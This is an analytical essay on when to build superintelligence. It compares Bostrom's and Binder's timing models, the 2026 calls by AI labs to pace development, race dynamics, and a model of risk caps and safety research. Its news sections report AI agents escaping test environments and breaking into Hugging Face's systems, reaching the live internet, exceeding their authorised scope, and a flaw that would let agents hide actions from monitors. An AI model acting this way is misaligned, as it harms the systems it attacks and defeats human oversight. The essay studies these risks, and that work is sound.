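- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

He explains the last of these with the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the moment comes, "not today" seems reasonable. The model itself doesn't have this fault, although one reader thought a planner who repeated the calculation every year might always get the answer "wait three more years". The risk falls during the wait, so the remaining delay shrinks too. But if the planners change, and the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to leave the risk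 to the next.

Who imposes the pause also matters. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or permanent. A tightly enforced international ban would stop work from moving abroad, but if it lasted too long, there would be no country left where work could resume.

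Bostrom's preferred kind of pause may be too short for his own model. He writes that any lead the front-runner now has is only a few months. That may be enough for the first and most productive stage, but not for the 1.3 years the scenario calls for when the starting risk is 50 percent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

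### When future generations count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites an earlier timing model, Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which has nearly the same mathematics but a different aim. Binder wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives, not how long its present members live. The drawback of waiting is therefore the background hazard (the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first), rather than individual deaths.

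If the background hazard is b and the launch risk after t years is p(t), humanity's overall chance of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p(t), grows at a proportional rate higher than the background hazard b. The best time to launch is when that rate has fallen to b. If research reduces the launch risk p(t) at a steady proportional rate r, this happens when the risk is b/(b + r).

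In Binder's example, humanity has a 0.1 percent background chance of dying out each year, and the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is when that risk is just under 1 percent. With the same safety progress, Bostrom's first timing model justifies launching at a 19 percent risk, because it assumes that each year of waiting brings the deaths of 2.5 percent of living people rather than a 0.1 percent chance of extinction.

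| Starting risk | Best delay for people now alive (Bostrom) | Best delay for humanity's survival (Binder's example) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 42 years |

At Bostrom's assumed death rate, most people now alive would die before the longer delays ended and so would miss the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who counts only existing people therefore cannot accept those delays, but someone who counts all future generations can, because people born later would still benefit.

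Binder also points out that sharing a safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely, even if the technique makes the system safer, because it could lead a government to launch too early. A government that fears nuclear war may face a 1 percent annual risk to its own survival, and by the same formula it should launch once the risk from launching is below about 9 percent. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts this risk from 12 to 6 percent, the government launches, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it was below 1 percent.

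Bostrom had argued earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because so much value lies in the future. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful launch would give humanity a billion good years. Launching a million years later would lose a thousandth of that, so raising the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point would make up for the delay.

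In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. On that valuation, a reduction of about six millionths of a percentage point would outweigh the 620 million deaths that occur in a decade.

Such long delays make sense only if humanity could survive them, and at Binder's hazard it almost certainly would not. Even with a hazard a hundred times lower, safety progress of 10 percent a year would make a 20 percent launch risk acceptable within about 73 years. Waiting thousands of years is best only if the world is otherwise very safe and safety research is extremely slow.

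### Is it reasonable to leave future people out?

Bostrom says he doesn't endorse considering only existing people as his overall view. He defends this approach as one part of a complicated moral question that is worth studying separately, and he has left the analysis that includes future generations for later. Häggström calls this passage a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom can retreat to it whenever someone attacks the conclusion, while readers remember the advice to hurry. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half might come too late.

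*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that its analysis supports no particular policy. But as one commenter objected, it also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. A policymaker who read only that sentence could easily miss the condition it depends on.

Commenters also disagreed about whether ordinary people care about future generations. One thought most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on later ones.

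The model's results change a lot if people care even a little about later generations. A commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, people unwilling to make this sacrifice do best to wait eight months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. People willing to make it would wait 11 years, which lowers their life expectancy to 1,008 years and the launch risk to about 6 percent. Launching immediately was not the best choice in any of the recalculated cases. The advice to launch within months therefore depends on assuming that people care almost nothing about later generations, which is a much stronger assumption than that they care more about themselves.

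### Preferences and consent

Even for existing people, the model counts only the length and quality of their lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and life to remain understandable to them. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to launch sooner for hers. But a wish for humanity to continue isn't offset in this way, and he accepted that it belongs in the analysis he had postponed.

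Häggström thinks most people would refuse a gamble of this kind outright. If asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would react with disbelief rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. An analyst could reply that they haven't thought it through, but launching on that basis would override what they say they want. He considers unanimous consent too strict a requirement, because it would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

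When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that working out the odds can help whoever makes the decision. This is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but it doesn't justify comparing a launch to surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation and nobody can opt out of a launch. A young person who should accept a risk of only 13 percent would have to take the same risk as an old person who would accept 65 percent.

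Other commenters mentioned cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It may well fail, but it endangers nobody else. Bostrom thought there was some chance that current methods preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone has signed up.

The model also treats death as the worst result. Its formula has no term for fates worse than death, though any real chance of one would lower the acceptable risk. A commenter argued that a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that nobody would have an economic reason to do this once machines did all work better, and the first answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others.

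### A certain death for 97 percent

One reader tested the first result with a different bargain, in which a superintelligence could give 3 percent of people 1,400 more years only by killing the other 97 percent. If the survivors are chosen at random, each person has the same odds as in a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. The two are therefore equal in a model that counts only life expectancy, yet almost everyone would find the bargain monstrous.

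The reader then argued that the launch is worse, because a failed launch would leave nobody alive, while the bargain would leave 3 percent of humanity, or about 240 million people, who could have children. Anyone who rejects the bargain and cares at all about future generations should therefore reject the launch too.

Bostrom replied that his first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that he added the later models because the first leaves so much out. He also suggested two differences between the cases. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The bargain would also leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which is unfair even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

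The reader accepted the point about fairness but noted that the later models also allow high risks. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the timing model without discounting is after about nine years, when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing death is also less clear than it first appears, because a company that launches a system with a known 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

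## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the objection from rivals

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried something similar when each held back work on its most capable models. Their chief executives also called for industry-wide pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them for good.

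The main objection is that anyone who slows down gives rivals a chance to overtake them. Critics also argue that ideas and computing power accumulate during a pause, and that pausing delays cures. The two companies showed that a short pause is possible without an agreement, but nobody has measured how much safer the pause made their AI.

### The calls to slow down

In July the AI Futures Project published an essay that recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes two of the essay's six authors. Daniel Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings, including loss of control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Thomas Larsen wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. They proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China, but Kokotajlo admitted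 that their audience would probably not listen.

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 entries from that day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic employed nearly half of the signatories (533), followed by OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

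The signatories warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the necessary technical and legal tools. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about when to slow down.

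That same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach made the later calls more urgent. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) includes a longer extract, in which he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

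The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar request in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing AI development, which would last until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the most detailed account of how extra time would help. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

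He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour directly. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly assumes in his timing model that safety research is most productive once a capable system exists.

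Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

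### The replies

Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He now publicly agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay its own release without an agreement, but this does not restrain a less careful competitor.

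Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis in the plan. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These controls could give American companies time to slow down safely, but they make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is meant to protect everyone.

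On 30 November both companies published more specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait before using each new model to build the next, and he suggested starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

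OpenAI proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may be than people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Unlike Amodei's reason for delay, this one would still apply if alignment were solved.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to compare between versions of similar models. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in their ability to carry out long tasks, because models learn much of that ability in later training.

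### What the companies stopped

The pauses were short, and each covered only part of a company's work. The table leaves out delays that affected only the release of a finished model.

| Company and date | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of models intended for release, using rewards for good results | Two weeks | Security and alignment concerns after the Hugging Face breach |
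| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not a particular incident |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days per model | An experiment with a speed limit |

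Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the August slowdown in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, and Axios reported how long it lasted. During the September pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents had reached the live internet. OpenAI found no easy way for them to do so while hiding from its monitors.

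Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the finished model internally, including for research on the next one.

Anthropic had paused some work before its November announcement. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The November delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if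 he is not satisfied with safety progress by January.

These examples are evidence against the strongest form of the race objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no laboratory could slow down alone, yet both companies soon did. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of its announcement, which suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a disaster. But the rise may have had another cause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining major stock indexes.

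The safety benefit is harder to judge. OpenAI's pause led to repairs such as patched software and tighter network restrictions, which make it harder for a misaligned model to escape but don't reduce its misalignment. Nobody can observe what would have happened if training had continued in September, and OpenAI could have done some of the same security work without stopping.

### Why racing can look rational

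The race objection has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the version that supporters of racing have in mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking. The argument for racing has four assumptions:

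- Someone can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains this power.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

Suppose two countries score 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back prefers 4 to 3, and one that expects its rival to race prefers 2 to 0. Both therefore race and score 2 instead of 3.

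Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out most of the danger. A race increases the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, but also of a group misusing an aligned one, of a war to stop a rival from building AGI, of a collapse after many smaller disruptions, and of people gradually giving up control. The winner could suffer from these as much as the loser. The risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has reason to worry about the others.

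We can illustrate how this could change the game with invented deductions. Each country loses 2 points if only one races and 3 points if both do.

| What happens | Score without the danger | Score with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| A country holds back alone | 0 | −2 |

Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back, because 3 is better than 2, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

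Trust is decisive in this version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They add that a country can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. Trump's remark about winning could therefore increase the danger he wants to avoid if it convinces Chinese leaders that America will race whatever they do.

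Their case is weakest if racing adds only a slight risk, because the scores then stay close to the first column and racing is again the better choice. A government that doubts the dangers of AI will therefore see the prisoner's dilemma, while one that takes them seriously may see a game in which cooperation is stable.

### How a small lead reduces safety

Countries and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

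Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.1, and it would prefer a nearly 10 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by choosing a safety level of 0.2 or less, which leaves at least an 80 percent chance of disaster.

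Less hostile teams have less reason to take such risks. If each team thinks a rival's safe AI is half as good as its own, the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. Adding teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because the leader is then likely to have a close competitor.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut its precautions. This is a possible drawback of OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores. Competitors can use the scores to judge how close they are to OpenAI, but not to check whether it is keeping its safety promises. If companies published scores as part of an enforceable agreement, the scores could help them keep to the agreed pace.

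Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay fits within those leads, but the extra year or two he wants for alignment research does not, unless export controls widen the American lead or China also slows down.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that even two years would probably be too short. His group, AI Futures, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate with China. If that fails, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

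### How quickly a rival would catch up

Anthropic has itself argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for its use. The company says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls. Supporters of this view can want careful development at home without contradicting themselves, but each month of delay reduces the lead they want to keep.

Some safety rules cause little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the usual safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a good answer to people who oppose disclosure rules or testing because of China, but not to those who object to a long pause, which would set the US back much more.

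A rival's progress may also depend partly on the leader's. Suppose China is nine months behind, and American companies cut their speed by half. If Chinese progress continues at its old rate, China gains six months a year and catches up in a year and a half. But if half of China's progress comes from copying American advances, that half slows too. China then gains only three months a year and takes three years to catch up.

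mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow the open models that other countries release. The author calls this speculation. It is plausible for companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, but a country could respond to a slowdown by doing more research of its own. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, separates catching up from moving ahead, and doubts that China would then push the frontier much further. If he is right, a long American pause would cost the lead but would not necessarily put America far behind.

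Some people who make the race argument also gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings to win support for military partnerships and lighter regulation. Their interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not show that China is not racing.

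### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a pause stops only the training of large models, researchers can keep improving algorithms and companies can keep installing chips. Suppose a laboratory starts a training run every six months, and more chips and better algorithms let each run be four times as powerful as the last. If the laboratory skips one run, the next can be 16 times as powerful as the last one before the pause. People would then have to deal with a much stronger model without having learned from the one in between.

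The laboratory could avoid the jump by training the intermediate model first and studying it for six months. But a company that has fallen behind will be tempted to skip that step. If a slowdown also restricts research, less progress builds up to be used when it ends, which is one reason AI Futures prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research.

Lifland's estimates show how much the type of pause matters. The milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. In the second and third rows, the rule applies to every new model throughout the takeoff.

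| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Not estimated separately |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six weeks produce a delay of only a few days because Anthropic continues its other research while it waits. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay, and he calls the other figures highly uncertain medians. Even so, the accumulation objection looks strong against a pause in pretraining alone. A waiting period works better because it slows the feedback loop.

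Critics still think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down. He now assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would probably be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research in the meantime.

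Safety research can also build up during a pause, but some of it needs better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this as an argument for racing, since slowing AI would also slow alignment research if that research advances only as AI does. Amodei answers that researchers still have a lot to learn from current models. He is probably right for the first months of a pause, but nobody knows how long those models would remain useful to study, or whether the lessons would apply to much more capable ones.

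### What a delay costs

Amodei takes the harm of delay seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At Bostrom's daily death toll, about 0.8% of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would on average save more existing lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

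The pauses of 2026 did much less harm than a full year's delay would, because people could keep using existing AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November. And if a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably doesn't postpone the cures by much more.

### Checking that others have slowed down

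When the game includes the danger, a country holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Even a single company's promise is hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. Some indirect evidence comes from a document in which the company told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in that document would carry legal risk.

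A promise not to start a large pretraining run would be easier to check than the 14-day rule. Such a run uses many chips for a long time, so an inspector in the data centre could see whether it had started. The 14-day rule depends on what employees use a model for, and it allows safety research, so an inspector would have to decide whether an experiment on a model's reasoning was meant to make the model safer or more capable, and many experiments do both.

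Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could examine such details. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

An early review at OpenAI shows the value and the limits of outside evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

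Checking another country is harder, because its government may refuse to admit inspectors or hide a data centre from them. AI Futures wants companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Outsiders could then examine safety work without being able to copy the model, but rivals could also use the research methods that companies disclosed.

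In September the United States and China took a smaller step, agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement in his second essay. The hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't limit how fast either country trains new models or let one inspect the other's data centres.

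## A model of slowing down with a risk limit and a deadline

A government can slow its own AI companies without waiting for a treaty, but it has to decide what to limit and how much delay it can tolerate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four possible rules. In November, Gan used the project's example numbers to ask whether a government could keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. He found that it could, but only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is.

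### Four rules for slowing a company

| Rule | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research | What the chips are doing |
| Lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
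| Risk cap | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The project would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then move to either the minimum shares or the lag, and eventually to the risk cap. Its members are confident that strict limits should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, but disagree about whether to begin now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would instead define dangerous levels of automated research in advance and push companies to redirect their resources only after one company crossed such a level.

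Since auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, the second rule would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company that used those chips to improve its models would pay for the research and give the results to its competitors. However, companies would keep their secret methods out of the published work, which could make it less relevant to their real models.

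The lag has the largest effect if AI is rapidly speeding up its own research. People who doubt this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect, so they might accept it. The rule also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

The project prefers the risk cap because it restricts only what is dangerous. A company could stay under the cap by using a less efficient but safer design, and could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. But the assessors would have to use judgement, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is very loose by aviation standards, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

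### How safety research lowers the hazard

Gan's model covers the 18 months that the project expects a full-speed takeoff to last. At the start, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as computing power grows and as better models help with the work, so half of the gain in capability comes in the last three months. About three-quarters of the danger also comes in those months.

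Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects the current model and all later ones:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Each time S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves. When safety research gets 5 percent of computing power, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all computing power for safety would give this research 20 times as much, but it would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from studying the models the company already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the rate of learning is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74.

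### The least time that safety research needs

The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and at this rate the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days. Safety research must therefore reduce the hazard about 57-fold, or by 5.8 halvings.

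If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the halvings would add up to 17.2 months before rounding. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It can therefore meet the risk limit in time only if safety research is at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. If research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

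The same formula gives the required productivity for other ceilings and deadlines, with 1 standing for the assumed productivity.

| Ceiling | Least time for safety research | 6 months' delay allowed | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 20.1 months | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Gan's | 17.2 months | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Twice as high | 14.2 months | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

In this model, extending the deadline helps more than raising the risk limit. Doubling the permitted hazard saves only 2.9 months, the time the hazard takes to halve, whereas an agreement with the rival country might extend the deadline by years.

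Meeting the 0.57 minimum doesn't guarantee success, because it is calculated as if all the computing power went to safety work for the full 30 months, which would leave none for developing the AI.

### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's solution, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year and leaves its models as they are. It then follows the original development schedule exactly, but 12 months late.

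This is possible because computing power keeps growing during the wait. Suppose the company starts with 100 chips and would have used 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 chips, but it still needs only 50 to repeat the first day of the original schedule. That is 12.5 percent of the total, instead of the 50 percent it would have been without growth, so the company can continue safety research on the other 350. The same proportions hold throughout the replay, which ends in month 30.

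The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is above the 0.57 minimum mainly because the minimum includes only the danger of operating the final model. Reaching that model at full pace adds a step hazard of the same size, so the company needs one more halving, or 6.8 in total. At a productivity of 0.69, the first year provides 2.8 halvings and the replay provides 4. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a working plan nor shows that none exists.

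If research is as productive as assumed, the plan leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If productivity is only 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability, and the probability at full speed would be slightly more than 75 percent.

These results depend heavily on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. For example, a method for detecting lies in one model might fail on a successor that reasons differently. If half the knowledge became useless as capability rose over the takeoff, the plan would need a productivity of 1.07, more than Gan assumes.

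### What a year of delay buys

Gan also simulated versions of the project's four rules, adjusting each to use exactly a year of delay. He added a second kind of pause, in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety instead of customers. The table shows how each rule changes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive |
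|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Risk cap | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Lag | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The risk cap does badly because the simulated company carries on as usual until it reaches the cap around month 13, and only then slows down. Learn-then-replay obeys the same cap but leaves a risk of 2 percent instead of about 65 percent, because the company prepares before it has to. When research is weak, slowing down late is worse than not slowing down, because the company spends many more months operating a dangerous model.

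A monthly cap is also a weak guarantee. A hazard of 0.0492 a month adds up to about 1.48 over 30 months, or a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. A company could therefore obey the cap every month and still end up with a slightly higher total risk than it would at full speed. A limit on the cumulative hazard would avoid this, though it would require just as much safety research.

The project criticises fixed shares because they add most of their delay early in the takeoff, when the danger is low and AI cannot yet help much with safety research. In Gan's simulation, however, early delay works best because the knowledge it produces protects every later model. As in Binder's timing model, waiting is worthwhile only while it removes more hazard than it adds. A pause with safety research stops being worthwhile after month 16.7, because by then the existing model is too dangerous to keep running.

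Gan tested the project's view by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Under these assumptions, the best time to start a year-long pause moved from the first day to the tenth month. But starting then instead of on the first day lowered the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because both prolong exposure to dangerous models. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company waits while its models are fairly safe, then uses its additional chips to pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. This benefit depends on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make each step more dangerous.

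### Who gives up the computing power

With learn-then-replay at a productivity of 0.69, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The figure is low because services grow so fast that the first two years account for only about 7 percent of the five-year value. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months. A company without income could hardly keep doubling its computing power, and the plan fails without that doubling. Gan assumes the growth in computing power continues under any rule.

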